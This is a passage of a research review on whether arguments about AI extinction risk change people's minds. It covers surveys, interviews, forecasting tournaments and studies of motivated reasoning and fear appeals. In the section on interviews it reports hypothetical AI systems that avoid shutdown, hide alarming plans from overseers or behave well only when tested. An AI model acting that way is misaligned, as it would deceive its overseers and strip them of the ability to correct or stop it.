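The evidence that views shifted is much stronger for the effect on society than for safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured it with Bayes factors, which here are likelihood ratios comparing a real shift in views with no shift. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. To avoid repetition, they asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. Some of the apparent loss of confidence could therefore come from the change in questions. The question about society was the same both times, so it doesn't have this problem. The data were inconclusive on whether views shifted about humans losing control of AI, the topic closest to the conclusion of the four-step argument.

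The test of the Doomsday packet compared its readers only with their own earlier answers. Comparing them with the 718 people in the experiment who read neutral articles would have shown how much answers change without a warning. Even with that comparison, readers of the Doomsday packet could easily guess which way their answers were supposed to move.

The best-designed reading experiment is an older one that Scott Alexander ran on readers of his former blog, Slate Star Codex, and reported there in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He assigned people to one of five long essays by the last digit of their birth date, which is close to random. Four essays argued that AI is a serious risk. The fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Readers of the four essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo, and none of the four was significantly more persuasive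 than the others. Overall, concern rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

Alexander also worried that people would remember their first answer and adjust their second to please him, so he asked only half of them for their views beforehand. The two halves gave the same results. A commenter pointed out that people may still be more willing to endorse an earnest essay's claims just after reading it, whether or not they gave a number beforehand, and wondered if the result would hold for a researcher the readers liked less. The placebo group doesn't fully rule this out, because its members could tell that nobody was trying to convince them about AI. Most of the effect lasted a month, which makes politeness alone a less likely explanation, though about a third of those who took the first survey did not return for the second.

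Another commenter went through the data and found four people who gave the highest possible rating to three claims: that human-level AI would arrive this century, that a superintelligence would turn hostile, and that it would win. They put their own concern at 1 or 2 out of 10. (One of the questions asked what would happen if people made no particular effort to prevent it, so some of the four may simply have trusted that someone would.)

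### An evening with the author

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for many years. He spoke for 13 minutes and then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, who raised counterarguments. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able to understand human goals than other kinds of AI. The audience then had 13 minutes for questions.

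Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after a public event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people, out of about 180 present, who completed both surveys. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies go largely unimpeded.

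The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints, which makes the change look bigger than it was.

The effect depended heavily on how much people said they already knew:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
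|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One more person had heard nothing at all before that evening.)

This is roughly the pattern you would expect if the arguments had persuaded people. A newcomer may have good reason to raise her estimate after hearing an argument, while someone who has already taken it into account does not. But newcomers also tend to hold their opinions less firmly, so they may be quicker to go along with a confident speaker. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot may have decided that they couldn't have known much beforehand. That would put some of the people whose estimates changed most into the top row of the table.

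The experts' small drop could easily be due to chance, since it comes from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but call the result tentative. None of the ten moved towards the speaker's view.

The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift. This compares the hypothesis that people who changed their answers were as likely to go down as up with the hypothesis that their chance of going up was 29 in 35, the share who did go up. The ratio is strong evidence that the movement was mostly upward, but a polite audience would have moved mostly upward too. Kestin and Soares also take it as a sign of real changes of belief that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident in them. This is weak evidence, because someone who wants to please the speaker could report more confidence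 as readily as a higher number. The survey's anonymity is a better reason to think that politeness played a limited part, because people had little to gain by flattering a speaker who would never see their names.

Self-selection is a bigger problem. Even before Soares spoke, the audience's median estimate was 50%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unimpeded companies, had a median of 5%. People who choose to attend a talk on why everyone will die are probably more open to the idea than most. Fifteen of them are too few to show how newcomers in general would respond, and there was no later survey to show whether those who changed their estimates kept the new ones.

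### An hour with an interviewer

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, so most had agreed to an interview but had not sought out a discussion of catastrophe. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend.

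Gates put the case one step at a time and asked for a reaction to each. The first step was that people will eventually build AI with very general abilities, perhaps enough to replace everyone in their current jobs. At some point in the interview, 73 of the 97 interviewees said this would happen, though many thought it would take more than 50 years. Those who thought it would never happen most often said they couldn't see current methods leading to it. They were interviewed before ChatGPT came out, and some of them might answer differently now.

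Next, Gates asked them to imagine an AI that runs a company and is told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or causing bad side effects. The argument was that nobody knows how to express all of that in a form a machine can optimise, so the AI will end up pursuing something slightly different, which could be dangerous. Of the 95 who responded, 55 accepted this argument at some point and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both within an hour.

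The researchers who objected gave reasons such as these:

- Engineers will solve the problem in the ordinary course of developing AI.
- Companies will test the systems and fix faults before releasing them.
- Nobody will give an AI an objective that leads to such trouble.
- Humans fail to do what others intend too, so the danger is no worse than the one people already live with.
- The match between an AI's goals and ours doesn't have to be perfect.

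These are all rebuttals, though several are rather general. For example, "They'll test it" doesn't address whether tests would catch a system that behaves well only when tested.

Gates then suggested that the AI might notice that its plans fail whenever people switch it off, which is much the same point Russell makes with his coffee robot. If the people in charge read only a one-page memo before approving its plans, the AI could leave out whatever might alarm them. Of the 91 who responded, 55 accepted at some point that this gives intelligent systems an incentive to avoid being shut down, and that this is dangerous. The usual objections were that designers would choose a different objective and that people, or other AI systems, would keep watch. Seventeen researchers said that misuse of AI worried them more.

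A majority accepted each of the two arguments for danger, at least for part of the conversation. These counts lean toward acceptance because they include anyone who ever agreed, even if she changed her mind a few minutes later. One person sorted most of the researchers' answers into categories and could see everything else each researcher had said.

Five months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and asked whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said yes. The question didn't cover what the effect was, so a yes doesn't necessarily mean that the researcher had come round to Gates's view. Of those who had accepted the argument about misaligned goals, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Perhaps some of those who disagreed found the conversation interesting, or came away with a clearer idea of why they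 disagreed.

Some may have said yes out of politeness, since the person asking had spent most of an hour with them and had an obvious stake in the answer. There was also no comparison group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else, so it is unclear how many of the 51% would have said yes anyway. A second question, whether the interview had caused them to take any new action in their work, was harder to answer yes to just to be polite. Twelve said it had. Thirteen of the 97 had said during the interview that they might be interested in working on alignment, but none of them were among the twelve.

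During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people Gates asked said they had changed their minds about something. The share is probably lower among researchers in general, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds.

### Familiarity and concern among AI experts

Many AI researchers hadn't heard of alignment in 2022, so perhaps those who dismiss the danger don't know the case for it. Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements, which Field drew from transcripts of 42 of Gates's interviews.

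Most of Field's respondents knew little about the theory. When asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that Thorstad attacks, only 21% said they knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew more were more worried. For example, 15% of the people familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

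The survey gives only weak support for that. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Part of that correlation may come from the AI safety researchers, who made up about a tenth of the sample. They know the vocabulary of their field, and most chose it because they were worried. Reading about the danger may make people worry, but people who are already interested in it also read more about it. The response rate was 10%, so it is also hard to know whose views are missing.

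Field included a small experiment that addresses the question more directly. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment and an urgent account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants' views shifted slightly towards concern afterwards, but the effect wasn't significant. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have missed a modest effect. Each passage also took less than five minutes to read, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond if they knew the literature.

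Some of those who were unmoved had read the passage closely enough to object to it. One compared forecasts of rapid AI progress to extrapolating Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, until a transistor is smaller than physics allows. This reader disputed step 1 and plainly understood what the passage claimed. A better test of Field's explanation would be to find sceptics who know the arguments thoroughly and see whether they still disagree.

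### Months of debate

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed teams. The organisers offered money both for accuracy and for explanations that persuaded others.

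After months of discussion, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were about 2% and 12%. The discussion had done very little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

Politeness can't explain this result, since it would have made people converge. The participants had no speaker to please, and they stood to gain by persuading each other. But people have reasons to keep their views that have nothing to do with the arguments. Someone who has spent years working on a danger, or who is proud of not falling for dramatic predictions, may find it embarrassing to change their mind in front of colleagues. The experts also chose to take part, and many had ties to the effective altruism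 movement, which has long taken the risk from AI seriously, so they weren't a random sample of people who know about AI.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, smaller project by some of the same researchers to find out what the disagreement was about. They recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and had them study each other's arguments for eight weeks in the spring of 2023. In this method, called adversarial collaboration, opponents work together on a shared account of where they differ. After the project, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

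The researchers looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk of catastrophe. They asked participants how likely they thought each answer was, and what their estimate would be if it turned out to be true. Finding a crux that would bring two people's estimates closer is surprisingly hard. Suppose one person puts the risk at 20% and another at 0.1%, and both think a certain test has a 50% chance of going badly. If it goes badly, the first will raise their estimate to 30% and the second to 0.2%. If it goes well, the first will lower theirs to 10% and the second to almost zero. The gap between them will be either about 30 points or about 10, so on average it stays at about 20. They can expect the test to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is to go badly.

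The best short-term crux that Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. The other questions about the next few years would close even less of it.

The two groups agreed on more than you would guess from these numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that people would develop AI more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work by 2100, so they agreed on step 1. Their forecasts were also much closer over the very long run. For a wider range of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics expected things to go more slowly, with time for people to respond,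 and they wanted much stronger evidence before giving a high probability to something as extreme as extinction in this century. The worried group thought that creating something more capable than humans was dangerous enough that the sceptics should have to explain why it would go well.

Rosenberg and colleagues found little sign that either side had failed to engage with the other's arguments. The study had only 22 participants, most of whom arrived with firm views, so it can't show how sceptics in general would respond. But its sceptics had spent eight weeks on the case, which counts against the idea that people who reject the conclusion must not have heard the case properly.

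### How the near-term forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament also included questions about the next few years. By the summer of 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score many of them, and it published the results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Across all subjects, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, but both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to results like those AI systems later achieved.

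| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, the superforecasters had given these outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. The median superforecaster had expected an Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

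Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, and that one surprise explains most of all four results. The results are therefore closer to one test than to four, and they are not enough to conclude that the more worried people have turned out to be right. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios, as one could for separate medical tests, would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by more than 60 to 1, but that overstates the evidence because the results aren't independent.

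The short-term questions are also a poor test of what sceptics like those in the adversarial collaboration mainly doubted, which was that powerful AI would lead to extinction by 2100. Progress on mathematics problems is evidence about step 1 and how soon it might come true, but these sceptics already accepted that step for this century. If AI arrives earlier than they expected, there will be less time to prepare, and that should raise their estimates somewhat. But a gold medal in mathematics is very little evidence about whether people would lose control of the system that won it. The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risk, so trusting only the most accurate forecasters would leave much the same disagreement.

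## Do people reject conclusions because they are unwelcome?

The sceptics who spent eight weeks studying the case for danger from AI still put the chance of a catastrophe this century at only about one in a thousand. They may have weighed the case fairly and found it weak. But hardly anyone wants the conclusion to be true, and people may reject it for that reason without noticing. Since the 1970s, psychologists have run experiments to test whether wishes affect beliefs in this way. Most of these experiments concern health, politics or crime. It is hard to show that a wish caused a belief.

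### How a wish can affect a belief

People can't usually believe something just because they would like to. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argues that wishes affect beliefs indirectly, by changing which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind. Someone who wants a certain conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. For example, a student who hopes to do well may remember more of his successes than his failures, and may come up with a theory about why his personality suits academic work. He feels objective because each part of the case is reasonable. He doesn't notice that if he had wanted the opposite conclusion, he would have remembered other things and might have built an equally good case for it.

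People who can't find a respectable reason for the conclusion they want have to give it up. Kunda thinks people often accept unwelcome conclusions when the arguments are strong.

What people want to be true can also affect when they stop looking for evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes two experiments by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992). In one, they told people they were testing for a dangerous enzyme deficiency and had them put saliva on a test strip. They told some that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Those hoping for green waited much longer before they accepted the result. In the other experiment, people judged a student's intelligence from unflattering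 information on cards. People who disliked him stopped after a few cards, while people who liked him kept going, hoping to find something nice to say.

People sometimes choose a better method of reasoning because they want a particular conclusion. Kunda describes an experiment by Ginossar and Trope (1987) in which a witness says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was green. Suppose the witness is right 80% of the time, but only 15% of the city's cabs are green. The chance that the cab was green is then only about 41%, because the witness could have mistaken one of the many other cabs for a green one. People typically ignore the base rate, here the share of cabs that are green, and give too high an answer. But when the experimenters asked them to answer as the green cab company's lawyer, they took it into account. The experiment didn't show whether they would also have used a base rate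 that hurt their client. Similarly, someone who dislikes a prediction of doom may be the first to ask how often earlier ones came true.

### Judging evidence about capital punishment

In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) studied 48 undergraduates who supported or opposed capital punishment. The students read two supposed studies, one finding that capital punishment deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Students on both sides found the study that agreed with them more convincing and thought its methods were better. They criticised the other for flaws such as a small sample or a missing control. These were reasonable criticisms, but the students applied them according to which result they liked. After reading the same mixed evidence, students on both sides reported holding their original views more strongly.

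Kunda points out that the experimenters supplied the criticisms and counterarguments, so the students didn't have to think of their own. Before the students saw these, reading a single study moved them towards its conclusion, whichever side they had started on. This fits Kunda's view, that people refute unwelcome evidence if they can and believe it if they can't, better than the popular idea that people ignore it.

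Later studies suggest that mixed evidence doesn't often push opposing sides further apart. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies and again found that people judged essays by whether they agreed with them. On capital punishment, the two sides also moved apart, according to people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed. But such reports are a fairly weak measure, since someone who has just attacked the other side's case may feel more certain and still give the same answer as before if asked their position. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) distinguishes people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who had no real position and formed a moderate one. It found that moves from moderate to extreme were infrequent.

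The bias in judging evidence has held up better. *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996) found that people spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them and judged them to be weaker. So a sceptic with many objections to an argument about AI may simply have looked harder for them, as may someone who expects catastrophe and has many objections to the sceptic's arguments.

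### Disliking the remedy

Some conclusions are unwelcome because of what people would have to do about them. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) suggests that many Republicans doubt climate science because they dislike the usual remedies, rather than because they find the problem more frightening than Democrats do.

The main result comes from an experiment reported in Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014). Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, followed by a proposed remedy. When the remedy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of the Republicans said they believed temperatures would rise at least that much, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation in green technology. The remedy made no difference to the Democrats' answers. In another experiment, about violent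 home break-ins, the remedy was either looser or tighter gun control. When it was looser gun control, people who favoured gun control tended to play down how often break-ins happen.

Arguments that AI is dangerous usually come with a remedy too, such as strict regulation or a halt to the most advanced work. If Campbell and Kay are right, a person who strongly opposes a halt may think a catastrophe less likely than she would if the speaker had proposed prizes for safety research. The argument for the danger would be the same in both cases, so its premises couldn't explain the difference.

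The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, and the figures of 22% and 55% come only from the Republicans in one of them. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to expect smaller effects. It tested the ten most-cited climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well on both parties. The study measured attitudes and behaviour rather than temperature forecasts, so it doesn't test solution aversion directly, but an effect of 33 points looks very large beside the effects it found.

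*Solution spillover* (Kafka, Campbell and Kay, 2025) reports four newer experiments, which found that linking an issue to a liberal or conservative position can also make the two sides differ over how much the issue matters. A person can decide that a problem matters less without thinking it any less real, so this may help explain why people change the subject as well as why they deny a danger.

### Three readers of one report

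All these results have another possible explanation. Two people who both want only the truth can respond differently to the same evidence because they start from different beliefs or trust its source to different degrees. James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) made this objection to research on climate beliefs, and Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2020) made it to research on political reasoning more generally. According to Kunda, this objection was already the most damaging criticism of such research in the 1970s.

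Suppose Ann, Beth and Clare each give some danger a probability of 20%, or odds of 1:4. They then read in a report that the danger is real.

Ann trusts the report. She thinks it had an 80% chance of reaching this conclusion if the danger is real, and a 20% chance if it isn't. For her the report has a likelihood ratio of 4, so her odds that the danger is real rise from 1:4 to 4:4, a probability of 50%.

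Beth thinks the authors would warn of catastrophe almost regardless of whether the danger is real. She puts the chances at 96% if it is and 80% if it isn't, a ratio of 1.2. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 1.2:4, a probability of 23%.

Clare trusts the authors as much as Ann, but she finds the conclusion unwelcome and, without realising it, multiplies the ratio by 0.3. Since 4 × 0.3 is also 1.2, she ends up at 23% too.

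Only Clare's reasoning is motivated, but nobody could tell that from her answer. Beth may be wrong about the authors, but her conclusion follows from what she thinks of them.

It might seem that Clare would give herself away if the authors published a reassuring report instead. She would happily accept it after brushing off the alarming one. But so would Beth:

| Reader | After an alarming report | After a reassuring report |
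|---|---|---|
| Ann, who trusts the authors | 50% | 6% |
| Beth, who thinks they nearly always sound the alarm | 23% | 5% |
| Clare, who trusts them but discounts bad news | 23% | 6% |

Beth thinks there is a 4% chance that these authors would say something reassuring if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it weren't, so she takes their reassurance very seriously. An observer would see her believe good news and dismiss bad news, even though she has no preference.

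Different starting points cause the same problem. Someone who began at 1% and trusted the report as much as Ann did would rise only to about 4%. She might also reasonably suspect a mistake in the report, just as a doctor might repeat a test that finds a very rare disease. A student with good reasons to think that capital punishment deters crime would therefore look harder for mistakes in a study that found it didn't. Even the people with the test strips had some reason to double-check a result that showed a dangerous deficiency if they felt well.

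The same goes for solution aversion. A Republican who reads a warning about the climate followed by a call for a carbon tax may conclude that the author is a political opponent who would issue such warnings anyway. If the author recommends free-market innovation instead, the reader has less reason to think so. A Republican who reasons this way would be behaving like Beth, and trust would explain the result.

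None of this shows that people like Clare are rare. Even Beth might distrust the authors because their earlier reports upset her, which would make her reasoning motivated too, but at an earlier stage. But an experiment in which people reject unwelcome evidence can't show by itself how many of them reason like Clare and how many like Beth.

### Experiments that change the motive

To tell them apart, a researcher has to change what people want without changing their beliefs or trust. If the conclusion stopped being unwelcome, Clare would go up to 50% and Beth would stay at 23%.

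In a 1987 study, Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risks as serious. Among men, who had nothing to fear from the article, heavy and light consumers did not differ in this way. This favours motive over the explanation that heavy consumers already thought caffeine was harmless, though Kunda had to assume that the men and women started with similar beliefs.

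*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) had better control over what people wanted. In the first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam wore a wrist electrode set to give a shock they had rated as painful. A striped pattern flashed on a screen for 0.15 seconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. In some rounds a left tilt meant a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds, and in others a right tilt did. Their answers could not prevent the shock, and they earned money for accuracy, so their best strategy was to report what they saw.

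People recognised patterns that threatened a shock less often than harmless ones. The experiment's design rules out most explanations other than the threat being unwelcome. The two kinds of pattern were equally likely, and there was no author to distrust. The threat also switched between left and right, so a general tendency to see one of them couldn't explain the results. Three more experiments replaced the shocks with losses of money.

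| Threat | Task | People | Drop in accuracy when the pattern was threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 60 | 4.1 points |
| Losing money | Judge the tilt of one pattern | 221 | 16.5 points |
| Losing money | Judge the overall tilt of eight patterns | 426 | 4.3 points |
| Losing money | Judge which of two colours most of 100 dots have | 407 | 8.5 points |

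On average, people were right 78.1% of the time about harmless patterns and 69.8% of the time about threatening ones. The gap was wider for patterns that were harder to judge. In the experiment with shocks, it was about 2 percentage points for the easiest patterns and about 8 for the hardest.

Engelmann and colleagues also varied the bonus for a correct answer, which in the third experiment was either £0.05 or £10. In the first three experiments, the larger bonus did not reduce wishful thinking, although people took longer to answer and said they concentrated more. That may be because effort isn't much use once the pattern has disappeared. In the experiment with the dots, people had up to 40 seconds and could count them. Those who said they sometimes counted showed less wishful thinking when the bonus was larger. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed no significant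 wishful thinking. So the larger bonus seems to have helped by getting people to collect better evidence, not by making them more honest with themselves about the evidence they already had.

This is a little discouraging for anyone who hopes that people who care enough about the truth will judge an argument about catastrophe fairly. They can't check the argument as they could count dots, because much of what they would like to know about future AI systems is not yet available to anyone. But people can have reasons other than a bonus to care about accuracy. Kunda reviews experiments in which expecting to justify their judgements to others made people less prone to several common errors, though not all. In some of these experiments, this helped only if people were told before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify their judgements.

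There are also reasons not to extrapolate too far from the experiments. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but did not significantly increase their wishful thinking, so we shouldn't assume that the prospect of extinction produces an enormous amount of it. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, wishful thinking was about 14 points when the money at stake was described as a loss, but there was a small bias towards pessimism when it was described as a gain. People also differed fairly consistently, and some leaned towards the worse outcome, so we can't infer from the average that any particular sceptic is deceiving herself. Finally, participants were deciding what they had seen for a fraction of a second, which is very different from deciding whether a four-step argument is sound.

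Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024), in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, studied a more publicly disputed belief. In the main comparison, they let about 800 American adults choose whether to take a $20 donation away from a climate cause and keep it. About 800 others could only decide how to divide $20 between two climate charities. Everyone then guessed how many climate scientists out of 100 doubt that human activities are the main cause of global warming, and could earn money for an accurate guess. Those who could take the donation had a motive to believe that many scientists doubt it, because that would make them feel better about taking the money.

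Forty-one per cent of the people who could take the money did so. But on average they guessed that 33 scientists were doubtful, while the other group guessed 36. This small difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction to a self-serving shift. The data are consistent with a self-serving shift of at most about one scientist in a hundred. In a separate comparison, people who could take the money were no more likely to choose a video that played down climate change. The journal had accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data, so they couldn't have searched for a result that suited them.

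This is strong evidence against one kind of motivated denial, in which people talk themselves out of a problem to excuse a selfish act. It is weaker evidence about people who are frightened, or whose friends and colleagues would be shocked if they changed their minds. Guilt over twenty dollars may also be too weak to shift a belief that people have held for years. Still, climate change is a standard example of motivated denial, and a large, careful experiment that gave people a motive to deny it found no effect on their beliefs.

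### Numeracy and good news

If motivated reasoning consists of finding plausible reasons, people who are good at finding reasons might do more of it. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, is the best-known defender of this idea. In *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, he writes that goals can steer careful analysis as well as gut reactions, and that this sometimes happens to expert scientists too.

In an experiment with 1,111 Americans, Kahan and colleagues (2017) showed some people the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream. In one version, 223 users of the cream got better and 75 got worse, while 107 non-users got better and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of non-users, but this is easy to miss because 223 is the biggest number. People who were good with numbers were more likely to notice it. Other people saw the same figures presented as data on banning concealed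 handguns. For them, being good with numbers helped mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than less numerate ones did.

The objection about prior beliefs applies here too. A numerate person may do the full calculation only when the obvious answer surprises her. This is a sensible way to save effort, and it would produce the same pattern even if she didn't care which answer was right. The pattern itself is also in doubt, because Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large sample of Americans. It is too early to conclude that clever people who reject an argument are just better at fooling themselves.

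Researchers also disagree about whether people learn more from good news than from bad. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2011) asked people how likely they were to suffer various misfortunes, told them the average person's risk and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was better than they had expected. Engelmann and colleagues note that such studies did not experimentally vary what people wanted, and that critics think ordinary Bayesian updating can explain the results.

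People can change their estimates more after good news than after bad news without being optimistic. Suppose a woman has good reason to think that her odds of getting a certain illness are double the average person's. She believes the average risk is 30%, so she puts her own at 46%. If she learns that the average is really 20%, she should lower her estimate to 33%, a change of 13 points. If she learns that it is really 40%, she should raise it to 57%, a change of 11 points. For someone with half the average odds, the bad news would cause the larger change. Shah and colleagues (2016) argued that problems of this kind could make unbiased people look optimistic. Burton and colleagues (2022) then found the same lopsided changes for neutral events, which people have no particular reason to hope for or fear.

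### Motivated reasoning about technological catastrophe

None of these experiments concerned a catastrophe caused by technology. In other studies, people read or heard the case that AI is dangerous. Some of those studies varied which argument people read, but none varied how much people wanted the conclusion to be false, so they don't show whether people reject it because it is unwelcome.

The experiments with shocks and losses make it plausible that some people think a catastrophe unlikely partly because they dread it. Engelmann and colleagues found the most wishful thinking where the evidence was ambiguous, as it is about future AI. But the conclusion may not be unwelcome to everyone. Someone who already dislikes technology companies may be pleased to hear that their products are dangerous, whereas an engineer who has spent ten years building AI may have more to lose by believing it than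 by wrongly rejecting it.

Solution aversion would probably be the easiest thing to test. A researcher could give everyone the same four-step argument by the same author, then randomly assign each person to read somebody else's proposed remedy, either a ban on the most advanced AI or prizes for safety research. She would need to ask how much they trusted the author, in case the ban made the whole argument look political. She would also need to ask how likely a catastrophe is *if nobody adopts the remedy*, since a person who expects a ban to work could otherwise reasonably give a lower number.

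## Does fear make people turn away?

People often say that others dismiss talk of nuclear war or dangerous AI because it scares them. On this view, listeners understand the argument but reject it because they can't bear the thought that it might be right. Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking in experiments with electric shocks, which gives this view some support. But someone who has heard an argument about AI can think about it for days, and in that time fear could just as easily make her pay closer attention.

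Psychologists have studied this question mostly through "fear appeals", messages that try to frighten people into protecting themselves. In a 1953 experiment, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students one of three lectures on dental hygiene. A week later, a net 36% of those who heard the mildest lecture had moved towards the recommended habits, compared with 8% of those who heard the most frightening one. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Janis and Feshbach identified three reactions to alarming messages: people stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or lose interest and play down the threat. People also react in these ways to speakers who are boring or wrong, so the reactions don't show that anyone was afraid.

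### Witte's model

Many other experiments found instead that more frightening messages worked better. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the "extended parallel process model" in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain both results. Witte argues that fear itself leads people to reject a message, whereas their beliefs about the threat and what they can do about it may lead them to accept it.

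Suppose a woman who lives by a river reads that it may flood. In Witte's model, she responds in steps:

1. She judges the threat, meaning how bad a flood would be and how likely it is to affect her. If she thinks the water won't reach her house, she loses interest and does nothing.
2. If she thinks the threat is serious, she becomes afraid and considers what she could do. She asks herself whether sandbags would keep the water out (response efficacy) and whether she could lay enough of them in time (self-efficacy).
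3. If she thinks the answer to both is yes, she deals with the danger and starts filling sandbags.
4. If she thinks the answer to either is no, she deals with her fear instead. She may stop reading the forecasts, make fun of them, or decide that forecasters always exaggerate.

Under the model, people may dismiss a warning either because they never felt threatened or because they felt threatened and helpless. A speaker who wants to persuade them would have to show the first group that the danger is real and give the second something useful to do.

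An argument that AI may end human civilisation seems likely to make people feel helpless, because the threat is extreme and few listeners can do much about it alone. If Witte is right, people who find the argument convincing and see no remedy would be especially inclined to belittle it.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

Researchers combine many experiments in a meta-analysis to find out how fear appeals usually work. They express the results as *d*, the difference in standard deviations between people who got the frightening message and people who got a milder one or none. A positive *d* means the frightening message moved people towards its recommendation.

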